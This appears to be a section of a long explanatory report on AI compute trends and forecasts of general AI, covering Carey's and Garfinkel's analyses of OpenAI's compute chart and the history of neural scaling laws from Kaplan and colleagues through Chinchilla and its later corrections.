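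Carey used two rough methods to put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary runs. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had said the hardware cost up to $35 million, but other projects used it too, so Carey estimated AlphaGo Zero's share at $10–30 million. The final run would have cost $35 million at public rental prices, but Carey guessed Google's own costs were a tenth of that, so he estimated $3–10 million for the whole experiment.

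He set the limit for a private company at $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. He set the limit for the US government at $200 billion, or 1% of annual GDP. The Manhattan Project had cost nearly 1% of US GDP in 1945, and NASA's budget peaked at about 0.5% during the Apollo programme.

Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases, and getting to $200 billion takes 4.3. Carey made a small mistake in converting these into years. He treated 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, when it is the number of years per tenfold increase. The correct calculation is:

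tenfold increases in cost per year = 1/0.969 − 1/12 ≈ 0.95 (slow fall in price)

tenfold increases in cost per year = 1/0.969 − 1/4 ≈ 0.78 (fast fall in price)

The cost of the largest run therefore rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, where Carey had 1.1 to 1.4. The correction hardly changes his result:

| Who pays | Most they could spend on one experiment | Carey's estimate | Corrected estimate |
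|---|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion | 3.5 to 4.5 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| The US government | $200 billion | 5 to 6 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |

Mistakes in the inputs do not change the dates much either. If AlphaGo Zero cost $3 million or $30 million, the dates would move by only about half a year. Carey also considered specialised chips that would make computing 1,000 times cheaper on top of the normal fall in price. These would extend the trend by only three or four years, giving him an outer limit of about ten years. Sustaining the trend much longer would require the whole economy to grow tenfold or more each year. He stressed that these were upper bounds and that the trend could end sooner, for example if AI proved less profitable than expected.

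In a footnote, Carey called Brockman's five-year forecast "a bold prediction". By Carey's figures, the training run it implied, 145,000 times the size of AlphaGo Zero's, would cost between $80 billion and $560 billion after five years of ordinary price falls. New chips would have to cut the cost by a further factor of 4 to 28 to bring it within a $20 billion budget. Brockman expected new chips to help, so his forecast was possible, but it also required a company to spend its whole research budget on a single experiment.

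### Comparing the trend with the human brain

Carey then asked what the trend might reach before it became too expensive to continue. He reasoned that an AI should be able to learn what an 18-year-old has learned if it learned as efficiently as a person, had similar built-in knowledge and data, and had enough compute to simulate a brain for 18 years.

AI Impacts had collected estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, which ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. The median is close to the computing power needed to simulate the electrical behaviour of every neuron in some detail. Computing at the median rate for 18 years (1,000 petaflop/s for 6,570 days) comes to 6.6 million petaflop/s-days, which Carey rounded to 7 million.

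He added a harder target because AI systems learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to surpass the best human players, and a person playing one-hour games without a break would take 285 years to play that many. The hardest target, which Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described in 2012, was a simulation of the evolution of nervous systems, with 10^25 neurons running for a billion years.

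| Target | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | When the trend would get there |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated brain for 18 years, lowest estimate | 200 | Already passed |
| Simulated brain for 18 years, median estimate | 7 million | About 3.4 years |
| Simulated brain for 285 years, median estimate | 100 million | About 4.6 years |
| Simulated brain for 18 years, highest estimate | 7 × 10^13 | Not within ten years |
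| Evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^31 | Far beyond any of the limits |

With the mistake about years corrected, and if computing gets cheaper at the slower rate, a private company reaches the median 18-year target only just before its money runs out. It could afford about 7.3 million petaflop/s-days and would need 6.6 million. If the starting cost were $12 million instead of $10 million, the company would run out of money before reaching the target.

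The bigger difficulty is deciding which brain estimate to use as the target. The highest is more than a hundred billion times the lowest. AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times the compute of the lowest 18-year estimate, but it could only play Go. Either the low estimate is wrong or AlphaGo Zero's algorithm was much less efficient than a brain's, and the comparison can't show which.

Carey guessed that AGI would take much less compute than evolution had, because people would supply most of the algorithm. But he thought it might come after the 285-year target, since general intelligence probably needs more examples than Go does. It might also come before the target, because AlphaGo Zero started out knowing only the rules of Go, and the original AlphaGo, which first studied human games, needed about a tenth as many examples. Simulating a brain in detail might also take far more computing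 than the brain itself uses for thinking.

He also suggested a simpler test. AlphaGo Zero came about six years after AlexNet. Anyone who thinks AGI is further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet should expect AGI to take more than six years. The test makes people state their intuitions clearly, but it assumes the next six years will bring as much progress as the last six. AGI would take longer if the money ran out first.

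### Garfinkel's reversal

Ben Garfinkel, Carey's colleague in Oxford, argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (revised in February 2019) that the chart was more naturally a reason to expect less from AI. The growth in compute had surprised people. If they had underestimated how fast compute was growing, he reasoned, they must have overestimated how much progress each increase was producing. Citing Carey, he added that they must also have overestimated how long the growth could last.

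Suppose a forecaster in 2018 knew how much AI had improved in six years and thought that compute had followed Moore's law, growing about 12-fold, or 3.6 doublings. OpenAI then revealed that compute had doubled 18 times. Since the improvement was the same, each doubling must have contributed only about a fifth as much as the forecaster had thought. If the trend continues, progress continues at the same pace. If compute growth falls back to Moore's law, and compute was the only thing driving progress, then progress slows to about a fifth of its former rate. The chart therefore gives this forecaster some reason to expect a slowdown, and none to expect faster progress.

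Garfinkel called this "something like the default" interpretation. He wrote that observers nearly always worry when research spending grows quickly in other fields. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more on research without finding new drugs any faster. In his view, anyone who treats AI differently should explain why.

His conclusion assumes that compute was one of the main causes of progress, a premise he took from OpenAI's post. The more that better algorithms contributed, the less progress will slow when compute growth ends. The efficiency gains that Hernandez and Brown measured in 2020 suggest that algorithms contributed a good deal. His conclusion also assumes that forecasters were surprised. Researchers who had built the large systems knew roughly how many chips they had used, so they had less to correct.

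In a footnote, Garfinkel explained what could still support the optimistic interpretation. Someone would have to estimate the minimum compute needed to match the human brain, using evidence other than recent progress in AI, and show that this much compute will be available before growth reaches its limits. They would also have to argue that having it would be nearly enough to train systems that can do a large part of what people do. If all of that held, the chart would imply that the threshold was nearer than people had thought, perhaps five years away instead of ten. He found it very hard to make every part convincing.

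Carey's figures support Garfinkel's doubts about the argument. Estimates of the brain's compute differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude, a company could barely afford the median, and AlphaGo Zero gives no reason to think that passing a threshold is enough for AGI. But Garfinkel also claimed that, even if the argument succeeded, the data alone should only change how soon people who already expected "near-term AGI" expect it, and should not make it much more likely. That seems too strong. Getting from AlphaGo Zero to Carey's median 18-year target would take almost 18 years if compute doubled every 18 months, as in Moore's law, but only three and a half on OpenAI's trend. Someone who believed in that threshold would have good reason to consider AGI in the 2020s much more likely after seeing the chart.

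Garfinkel added that the data cover only the best-funded projects. If progress depends more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher, the chart has little bearing on it.

### What readers on two forums disagreed about

In March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk among other things, set out the dispute as an equation:

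capability = compute × algorithms

Here "algorithms" stands for how effectively a system uses its compute. The chart raised everyone's estimate of compute, so one of the other terms had to change. The post's author had first assumed that AI must be more capable than it looked. Garfinkel kept capability fixed and concluded that the algorithms must be worse than people had thought. The author conceded that this was probably the right default, but argued that researchers judge capability by how impressive new results seem, which leaves some room to revise their estimates.

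One commenter traced the disagreement to how people forecast. Some extend the recent rate of progress in AI capabilities. If they had not known how much compute that progress had required, the chart should lengthen their timelines. Others estimate how much compute a human-level system needs and when it will be available, and the chart should shorten their timelines. This is the best explanation in the debate of how careful people could draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. The commenter preferred thresholds because compute is easy to measure and nobody had a measure of capability with a known human level. That is a weak reason, since the threshold is as uncertain as any measure of capability.

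The post also argued that Carey had set his targets too high, because simulating a brain in physical detail takes more computation than the brain itself usefully performs. It used lower estimates, of up to 10^16 FLOP/s, which put the 18-year target at about 66,000 petaflop/s-days. If the trend was still holding, a $700 million project could reach that by late 2019. The author admitted having no good data on whether it was.

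The post estimated that AlphaZero had about as much computing power as a blackbird, based on the number of neurons in the bird's cortex, and presented this as evidence that better results were on the way. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that blackbirds are much more impressive than AlphaZero, since they manage in the real world and don't get millions of practice games. If the two have similar computing power, the comparison supports Garfinkel, because it suggests that AlphaZero's algorithms are poor.

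A later comment on *On AI and Compute* suggested that the 18-year target might be too low. A child's brain starts with a structure that evolved over a very long time, and AI researchers also use compute to find good designs and settings before the final run. A fair comparison would therefore include some of the compute used by evolution. How much to include depends on how far human insight can replace blind search, which nobody knew.

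The post's most worrying scenario for safety was a hardware overhang, a stock of affordable compute that lets capabilities jump once someone works out how to use it. Large companies and governments would have enough compute for a human-level system before anyone had the right algorithm. The last step would then be a software discovery, which outsiders would find harder to foresee or monitor than the construction of a data centre.

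### Hernandez and Bergal in 2020

Danny Hernandez, who had made the original chart with Amodei, knew the pessimistic interpretation well. Both Carey and Garfinkel thanked him for commenting on their drafts. When Koehler and colleagues asked him in May 2020 how the trend had changed his expectations, he called it "a modest update towards more progress". He agreed that progress would slow if compute had been driving it and compute stopped growing. He also said that the chart did not show whether compute mattered more than data or algorithms.

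He leaned towards faster progress because he thought important abilities might appear suddenly at some unknown level of compute. The methods behind AlexNet had existed for 10 or 20 years before computers were fast enough to make them useful. He also thought a human brain was mostly a chimpanzee brain scaled up about fourfold, though he noted that people dispute this. If a fourfold increase could make that much difference, a tenfold increase in an AI system might too.

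This argument relies on how much the trend would increase compute, so it does not need a good estimate of the brain's compute. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere within the next 15 tenfold increases. Five more years of OpenAI's trend would cover about five of those increases, giving a one-in-three chance of reaching the threshold. Five years of Moore's law would cover one, giving a one-in-15 chance. But someone who gives only a 10% chance that more compute could ever be enough would get about 3% and 0.7%. Hernandez told Koehler that people's prior beliefs "matter quite a bit here" and that he did not think anyone could make a definitive case.

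He was more confident about public support for academic research, which the 2019 addendum had also recommended. Universities had so much less compute than industry labs that academics were losing the ability to check the labs' results, and he wanted governments to supply the compute.

In a 2020 talk, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, AI Impacts researcher Asya Bergal used the trend as a possible reason to expect AGI later. She asked whether the chance of human-level AI within 20 years was below 5%. If it was, she thought, fewer altruistic people should go into machine learning, and safety research should concentrate more on foundations. She also worried that people who had warned of imminent AGI would lose credibility and be ignored when the danger was real.

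She calculated that higher spending alone could sustain 11.5-fold growth a year until 2022, when the largest run would cost $200 billion, up from $10 million in 2018. After that, growth would have to come from cheaper computing. She estimated that the compute a dollar could buy had grown about 1.2-fold a year from 2012 to 2016, and 1.5-fold to 3-fold a year since then, as companies designed chips for deep learning. Even 3-fold growth is far below 11.5-fold, and gains from specialised chips eventually run out. She had also become more sceptical because many of the hardware start-ups, on which Brockman had placed some of his hopes, had not yet been very successful.

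Falling prices could let the trend last longer than her 2022 date suggests, because spending would not have to grow as fast. If computing gets three times cheaper every year, spending has to rise only 3.8-fold a year to keep up with the trend, and would reach the $200 billion limit in about 2025. If computing gets only 1.5 times cheaper every year, spending would reach that limit in about 2023.

Bergal's chart included GPT-3, whose compute casts doubt on whether the trend still held in 2020. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had used roughly two and a half years earlier. Had the 2018 trend continued, the largest run would have grown by a factor of more than 400 in that time. Laboratories may have done larger runs without publishing them, but the largest published runs were already well below the trend.

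Bergal expected compute growth to slow, but she was not sure that AI progress would slow with it, because better algorithms might make up the difference. Her other two possible reasons for expecting a long wait were also inconclusive. Surveys of experts gave very different dates depending on how the question was asked, and forecasts that extended the previous 20 years of progress gave much later dates than those that extended only the last five. She also thought there was too little evidence to judge the claim that deep learning could never reach human level, for example because it can't learn cause and effect. She declined to answer her 5% question because her views were still changing wildly as she learned more.

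## The scaling laws of 2020 and their later correction

Brockman, Carey and Garfinkel argued about the compute trend without measurements of how a model's performance depends on the compute used to train it. Researchers at Baidu, a Chinese internet company, had already measured something close to this relation, and in January 2020 a team at OpenAI measured it directly for language models. Most of the OpenAI team's results have held up, but their advice on how to use additional compute was wrong.

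### Precursors, 2017 to 2019

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured how fast a network's errors fall as its training set grows. They trained leading networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on subsets of the data, each roughly twice as large as the one before. For each subset, they searched for the network size that did best on examples held back from training. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

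In all four fields, the errors followed a power law. Theoretical work had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but most measured exponents lay between −0.07 and −0.35. For image recognition the exponent was −0.309, so ten times as many training images halved the error rate. For models that predict text word by word it was −0.066, so ten times as much training text reduced the loss by only 14%.

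Better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Two quite different designs for language had almost exactly the same exponent, and Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed it. If that is generally true, a better design has the same effect as multiplying the training data by a fixed factor, and further progress still needs more data. The researchers also expected every curve to flatten eventually, because some examples are mislabeled and some outcomes are random, but none of their real tasks had reached that point.

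Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into one formula:

error = a × n^(−α) + b × m^(−β) + c

Here n is the number of training examples (or words), m is the number of parameters, and c is the floor. The researchers fitted a, b, α, β and c to each dataset. If only the model grows, the m term shrinks towards zero and the error levels off at a value that depends on the amount of data. The full version of the formula also covers networks that are too small, or have too little data, to do better than guessing.

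They then fitted the formula to small networks and used it to predict the errors of large ones. On ImageNet and a collection of Wikipedia text, they fitted it using at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and their predictions for the full-sized runs were typically within 5%. But their largest language model had 41 million parameters and was trained on 100 million words, which was small even in 2019.

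### The three laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers on the text of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. A standard run updated the model 250,000 times, using about 524,000 tokens each time, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the full dataset. Christiano, Hernandez and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, were among those who discussed the work with the team or commented on drafts, so some people in AI safety knew of the results early.

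The team fitted three laws:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13 parameters

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095, with D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10^13 tokens

L(C_min) = (C_c / C_min)^0.050, with C_c ≈ 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days

L is the loss, computed with natural logarithms and so measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). N is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. D is the number of tokens in the training set. C_min is the least compute that could reach a given loss. The team estimated it from their actual runs by removing the compute that large batches waste, using the critical batch size from the 2018 work on the gradient noise scale.

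N_c, D_c and C_c are the values at which each formula would give a loss of 1 nat. They depend on how the text is split into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attached no deeper meaning to them. Each law applies only when the other resources are plentiful. The law for N, for example, describes models trained on ample data until they stop improving.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / 1.5 × 10^9)^0.076 ≈ 2.30 nats

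A loss of 2.30 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 10%. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95, which brings it down to 2.18 nats and raises the typical probability to about 11%. The same arithmetic for all three laws gives:

| Resource | Reduction in loss from doubling it | Reduction from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
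|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5% | 16% | About 9,000-fold |
| Data | 6% | 20% | About 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 3% | 11% | About a million-fold |

Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. At the pace OpenAI reported in 2018, those 20 doublings take less than six years. The multiple is sensitive to the exponent, so the GPT-3 fit of 0.048 gave nearly two million. Compute has the smallest exponent because extra compute has to be split between a larger model and more data.

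Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape had little effect on its loss, even when they changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network did matter. LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and carries a memory forward, matched Transformers near the start of a passage but fell behind later in it. Models trained on the Reddit-linked pages also improved steadily on books and Wikipedia, though their loss on this unfamiliar text was higher by a roughly constant amount.

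The team had no theory to explain the laws. They wrote that without one it was hard to tell when the laws could be trusted.

### Why the advice was to build bigger models

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, by the same factors of 2 and 3 as in OpenAI's earlier counts. If the model reads each token once, then:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

With a fixed budget, doubling the model therefore halves the number of tokens it can read. To find the best balance, Kaplan and colleagues fitted another formula, in which S is the number of adjustments made during training (corrected for batch size) and S_c is a constant of about 2,100:

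L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

The term with N is the loss that remains however long the model trains. The term with S is the extra loss from stopping early, and it shrinks quickly because its exponent is ten times as large. For a given budget, the loss is lowest when shifting a little compute from size to training time, or back, makes no difference. That happens when:

0.077 × (N_c / N)^0.077 = 0.76 × (S_c / S)^0.76

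So a laboratory should stop training when the loss is still about 10% above the level a model of that size would eventually reach, and use the saved compute to train a larger model. Researchers more often trained to within about 2% of that level. The team estimated that stopping at 10% instead reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large, about an eighth as many parameter updates and 65% less compute.

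If the loss always ends up 10% above its eventual level, N has to grow fast enough to keep pulling that level down. The formulas imply that the best N grows as C^0.71. The team also measured it directly, by finding which model size had the lowest loss at each level of compute, and got:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

They considered this close agreement, but it is a little weaker than it appears because the 0.71 relies on a predicted exponent of 0.054 for the compute law. The measured exponent of 0.050 would give 0.66.

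Under the 2020 scaling laws, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Nearly all the additional text could go into larger batches, because the optimal number of training steps grew only as C^0.03, where C is compute. This was encouraging for anyone hoping to keep scaling up, since larger runs would need more chips but hardly any more sequential steps, and text would run short only slowly. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

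### The contradiction at 10,000 petaflop/s-days

The team noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. If data grows only as C^0.26 (their figure in this calculation), the data law lets the loss fall no faster than C^(−0.025), which they rounded to C^(−0.03). But the compute law predicts that the loss falls as C^(−0.050), so at some point it must predict a lower loss than the available data allows.

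They put that point at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, with a model of 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens of data and a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. They warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Using the rounded constants printed in their paper moves the crossing nearer to 10^5 petaflop/s-days, because the two curves meet at such a shallow angle that rounding shifts it substantially.

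The laws had to fail at or before that point. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that it might also be where a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model has some loss, and 1.7 nats per token would be a rough estimate of it. If the conjecture is right, making language models larger would stop improving them beyond a foreseeable size.

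They described this point as still many orders of magnitude away. By the formula above, a standard run of their largest model takes about 14 petaflop/s-days, so reaching the point would take about 700 times as much compute. Within months, GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which covered most of that distance on a logarithmic scale.

### Loss and useful ability

All these laws predict loss, whereas Brockman and Garfinkel were arguing about ability. Kaplan and colleagues were careful about the difference, writing that it would be important to find out "whether continued improvement on the loss translates into improvement on relevant language tasks." They also raised the opposite possibility, that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what models can do, much as steady economic growth does not show which technologies are behind it.

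The scaling laws can be used to predict roughly what loss a training run will reach, which nobody could do in 2018, but they cannot show what loss corresponds to writing a working program or running a company. Someone who expects AGI from scale also needs that link between loss and ability, and has to get it from elsewhere.

### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020 many of the same researchers tested whether the laws applied only to language. For *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers on small photographs, about 100 hours of video clips, pairs of pictures and captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. An image model predicts each colour value from the values before it, just as a language model predicts tokens.

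The losses again fell smoothly, but the formula now needed a constant:

L(x) = L_∞ + (x_0 / x)^α

Here x can be the number of parameters, the compute or the amount of data, and x_0 and α are fitted constants. L_∞ is the irreducible loss, which comes from randomness in the data. For example, no model, however large, can predict a fair coin with a loss below 1 bit per toss. The remaining term is the reducible loss, the only part that follows a power law.

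The researchers fitted the reducible loss per picture at several resolutions. The middle column below applies their fits to a budget of 1 petaflop/s-day:

| Picture size in pixels | Irreducible loss (nats) | Reducible loss at 1 petaflop/s-day (nats) | Compute to bring the reducible loss to 1 nat (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 602 | 4 | 1,900 |
| 16 × 16 | 2,026 | 43 | 1.7 × 10^10 |
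| 32 × 32 | 6,806 | 440 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

A nearly perfect model of 8 × 8 pixel images was feasible in 2020. If the fitted scaling law holds, a similar model of 32 × 32 images would take more compute than anyone will ever have. A smooth scaling law therefore doesn't guarantee that scaling can reach a given goal. Henighan and colleagues pointed out that practical tasks don't require a perfect model.

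They also found some evidence on how loss relates to ability. When they trained their image models further to label photographs, the labelling errors kept falling along a power law as the models grew, even at sizes where the loss on the original task had almost stopped improving. Much of what the models needed to recognise objects seemed to come with the last small reductions in loss. This is encouraging for the scaling hypothesis, but it covers only one task and one kind of model.

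The mathematics results were less encouraging. The researchers trained models on problems up to a certain difficulty and tested them on harder ones. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only as much as their better scores on familiar problems would predict. The researchers wrote that size gave no benefit to "strong generalization". If general intelligence includes solving problems unlike those in training, size alone did not improve that part of it here.

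Henighan and colleagues could not yet estimate the irreducible loss for language, even with data from GPT-3, because the loss curve had not flattened enough to indicate its limit.

They also calculated how the best model size grows with compute. The exponents for the different kinds of data lay between 0.64 and 0.75, close to the 0.73 for language. This agreement was weaker support for the earlier advice than it seemed, because the same group had got all the exponents with similar methods, again leaving embeddings out of the parameter count, and an error in the method could have affected them all. The group also cautioned that it had not yet trained any models at the scale where its advice would mean using far fewer tokens than parameters.

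### Chinchilla

Laboratories largely followed the advice to build bigger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens. A model from 2022 had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the advice at DeepMind with more than 400 training runs. Their models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance of size and data in three ways:

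- **Training curves:** they trained each model size for four different lengths of time, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- **Fixed budgets:** they chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A small model had too few parameters and a large one read too little text, so the losses formed a valley, and they fitted a parabola to find its lowest point.
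- **A fitted formula:** they fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs.

Their equation has the same form as Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula from 2019:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. For a fixed compute budget C = 6 × N × D, the loss is lowest when α × A / N^α equals β × B / D^β. If α and β are equal, the optimal N and D each grow in proportion to the square root of compute.

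All three methods gave nearly that result:

| Estimate | Exponent for size | Exponent for data | With ten times the compute, the model grows | And the data grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9-fold | 3.5-fold |

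The difference is small for one tenfold increase but grows over several. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 6,700 petaflop/s-days, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended 40 to 70 billion parameters. The 2020 fit gives around 500 billion or more for the same budget.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its recommendation by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as its predecessor, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another test collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, with Chinchilla doing worse on only four tasks. In 2021, competitive forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to be 63.4% in June 2023,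 a level Chinchilla passed more than a year early.

One pair of large models is not much evidence by itself, and this comparison was imperfect. The DeepMind team also changed the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into adjustments) and slightly changed how they split text into tokens. Chinchilla trained on four times as much text, so it was also more likely to have seen some of the test material. But the team had predicted the result from much smaller runs, and all their methods supported the same conclusion. The largest runs in the fixed-budget experiments used 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and Chinchilla used nearly 200 times as much.

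The correction also removes most of the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found. Under the data law, the loss can fall as C^(−0.0475) if data grows as the square root of compute, which is almost as fast as the compute law predicts. The crossing near 10^4 petaflop/s-days resulted largely from adding data too slowly, so it is weak evidence that language models run out of things to learn at that scale.

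The correction also made the supply of text much more important than in 2020, when it had seemed unlikely to matter much for a long time. By the training-curve estimate, a model as large as GPT-3 should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was, and a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on 21 trillion.

### Why the 2020 exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. Researchers usually lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, planned for about 130 billion tokens, and used losses from partway through those runs to estimate the losses of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the losses were worse than those of runs planned to end there.

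Such an error would distort the exponent because it is largest for small budgets. When short runs look worse than they should, the best choice for a small budget appears to be a smaller model trained for longer. The distortion fades as budgets grow, so the best model size seems to rise faster than it really does. Kaplan and colleagues had noted a related caveat in 2020, that short runs might tolerate a higher learning rate, but had not tested it.

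Two papers from 2024 identified a different main problem. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) pointed to the decision to leave embeddings out of the parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues' model with two layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million parameters without embeddings, but the embedding table for its 50,257 tokens adds 6.4 million. In their model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table adds only about 5%. From the small model to the large one, the count without embeddings grows 3,750-fold, while the full count grows only about 225-fold. Leaving out embeddings therefore greatly exaggerates how fast models grow, mostly among small models.

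Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate 20 models of the sizes used in 2020, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. When they counted parameters without embeddings, they got an exponent close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had found. The two results are therefore compatible, since the 2020 measurement could have given roughly that exponent even if Chinchilla's formula is exactly right. But because the simulation assumes the later formula, it cannot rule out other errors.

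Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained real models and reproduced the 2020 law on two datasets. They identified three causes of the discrepancy. One, closely related to the embeddings, was that the 2020 compute count left out the last layer, which produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the two-layer model above, that layer does about 16 times as much arithmetic as everything that was counted.

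Another cause was the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 training steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should finish training after 200 million tokens, long before that warmup ends. The remaining cause was that small and large models need different optimiser settings.

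After correcting all three, Porian and colleagues got excellent agreement with Chinchilla. They also found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential to the result, which counts against Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation. Their work is the best evidence on the question because they changed the suspected causes in actual training runs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the older explanation, that the error came from extrapolating from the early part of training.

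All these explanations concern small models or short runs, and more than half of the runs in 2020 were much smaller than DeepMind's. The error was also easy to miss. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss, so a wrong exponent wastes little compute until someone extrapolates a long way.

### Errors in the Chinchilla paper

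Chinchilla's analysis contained mistakes. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, reconstructed the data from the published plots and tried to repeat the fitted-formula estimate. The published formula did not fit the data. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the Chinchilla paper had rounded its results so much that the formula's predictions were off.

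The published range for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take more than 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind had probably used fewer than 500. Their corrected fit agreed with the training-curve and fixed-budget estimates. This strengthened the main conclusion, because the original fit had differed most from the other estimates.

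Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested how much mistakes in the parameter counts could change the results. Different ways of counting Chinchilla's parameters made no meaningful difference to the fit or to the recommended number of tokens per parameter. When they deliberately altered the counts, systematic errors could make the best ratio, otherwise roughly constant, change with scale, but the key results held under sizable changes. This fits the explanations for the 2020 error, because leaving a large table of parameters out of the count is a systematic error that matters more for smaller models.

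The fixed-budget method may have problems too. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites work by Czech and colleagues, also from 2026, on systematic biases in the parabolas the method fits.

### Which claims from 2020 survived

The central claim, that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models, data and compute grow together, still held after the correction, and DeepMind relied on it to plan Chinchilla. The 2020 laws set no lower limit on loss, which the team knew could not be right, and later formulas include one. Hoffmann and colleagues also agreed that the best use of compute is to stop training before a model has learned all it can, although they would stop much later. Each further reduction in loss still takes a larger multiple of the compute already used.

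The Chinchilla results contradicted the 2020 advice to put most new compute into model size, and the remark that big models may be more important than big data. Parameter count was a poor basis for forecasting when a model would gain a certain ability, because Chinchilla outperformed models several times its size. Forecasts based on total training compute hold up better, although Chinchilla also performed better than earlier models trained with the same compute.

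It is less clear how well the 2020 formula for the joint effect of size and data has held up. It puts both terms inside one bracket and raises the sum to a power, so the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. Chinchilla's formula adds the two terms without raising the sum to a power. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares how well the two formulas predict runs whose ratio of tokens to parameters differs from the one used for fitting. The 2020 formula explained on average 50% of the variation in loss and Chinchilla's 78%, though some of the gap came from fits of the 2020 formula that had failed to converge. But *Skaling* (2026) combines the 2020 way of linking size and data with Chinchilla's exponents and has lower errors than Chinchilla's formula in most of its tests, so the structure of the 2020 formula may have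 been better than its fitted values.

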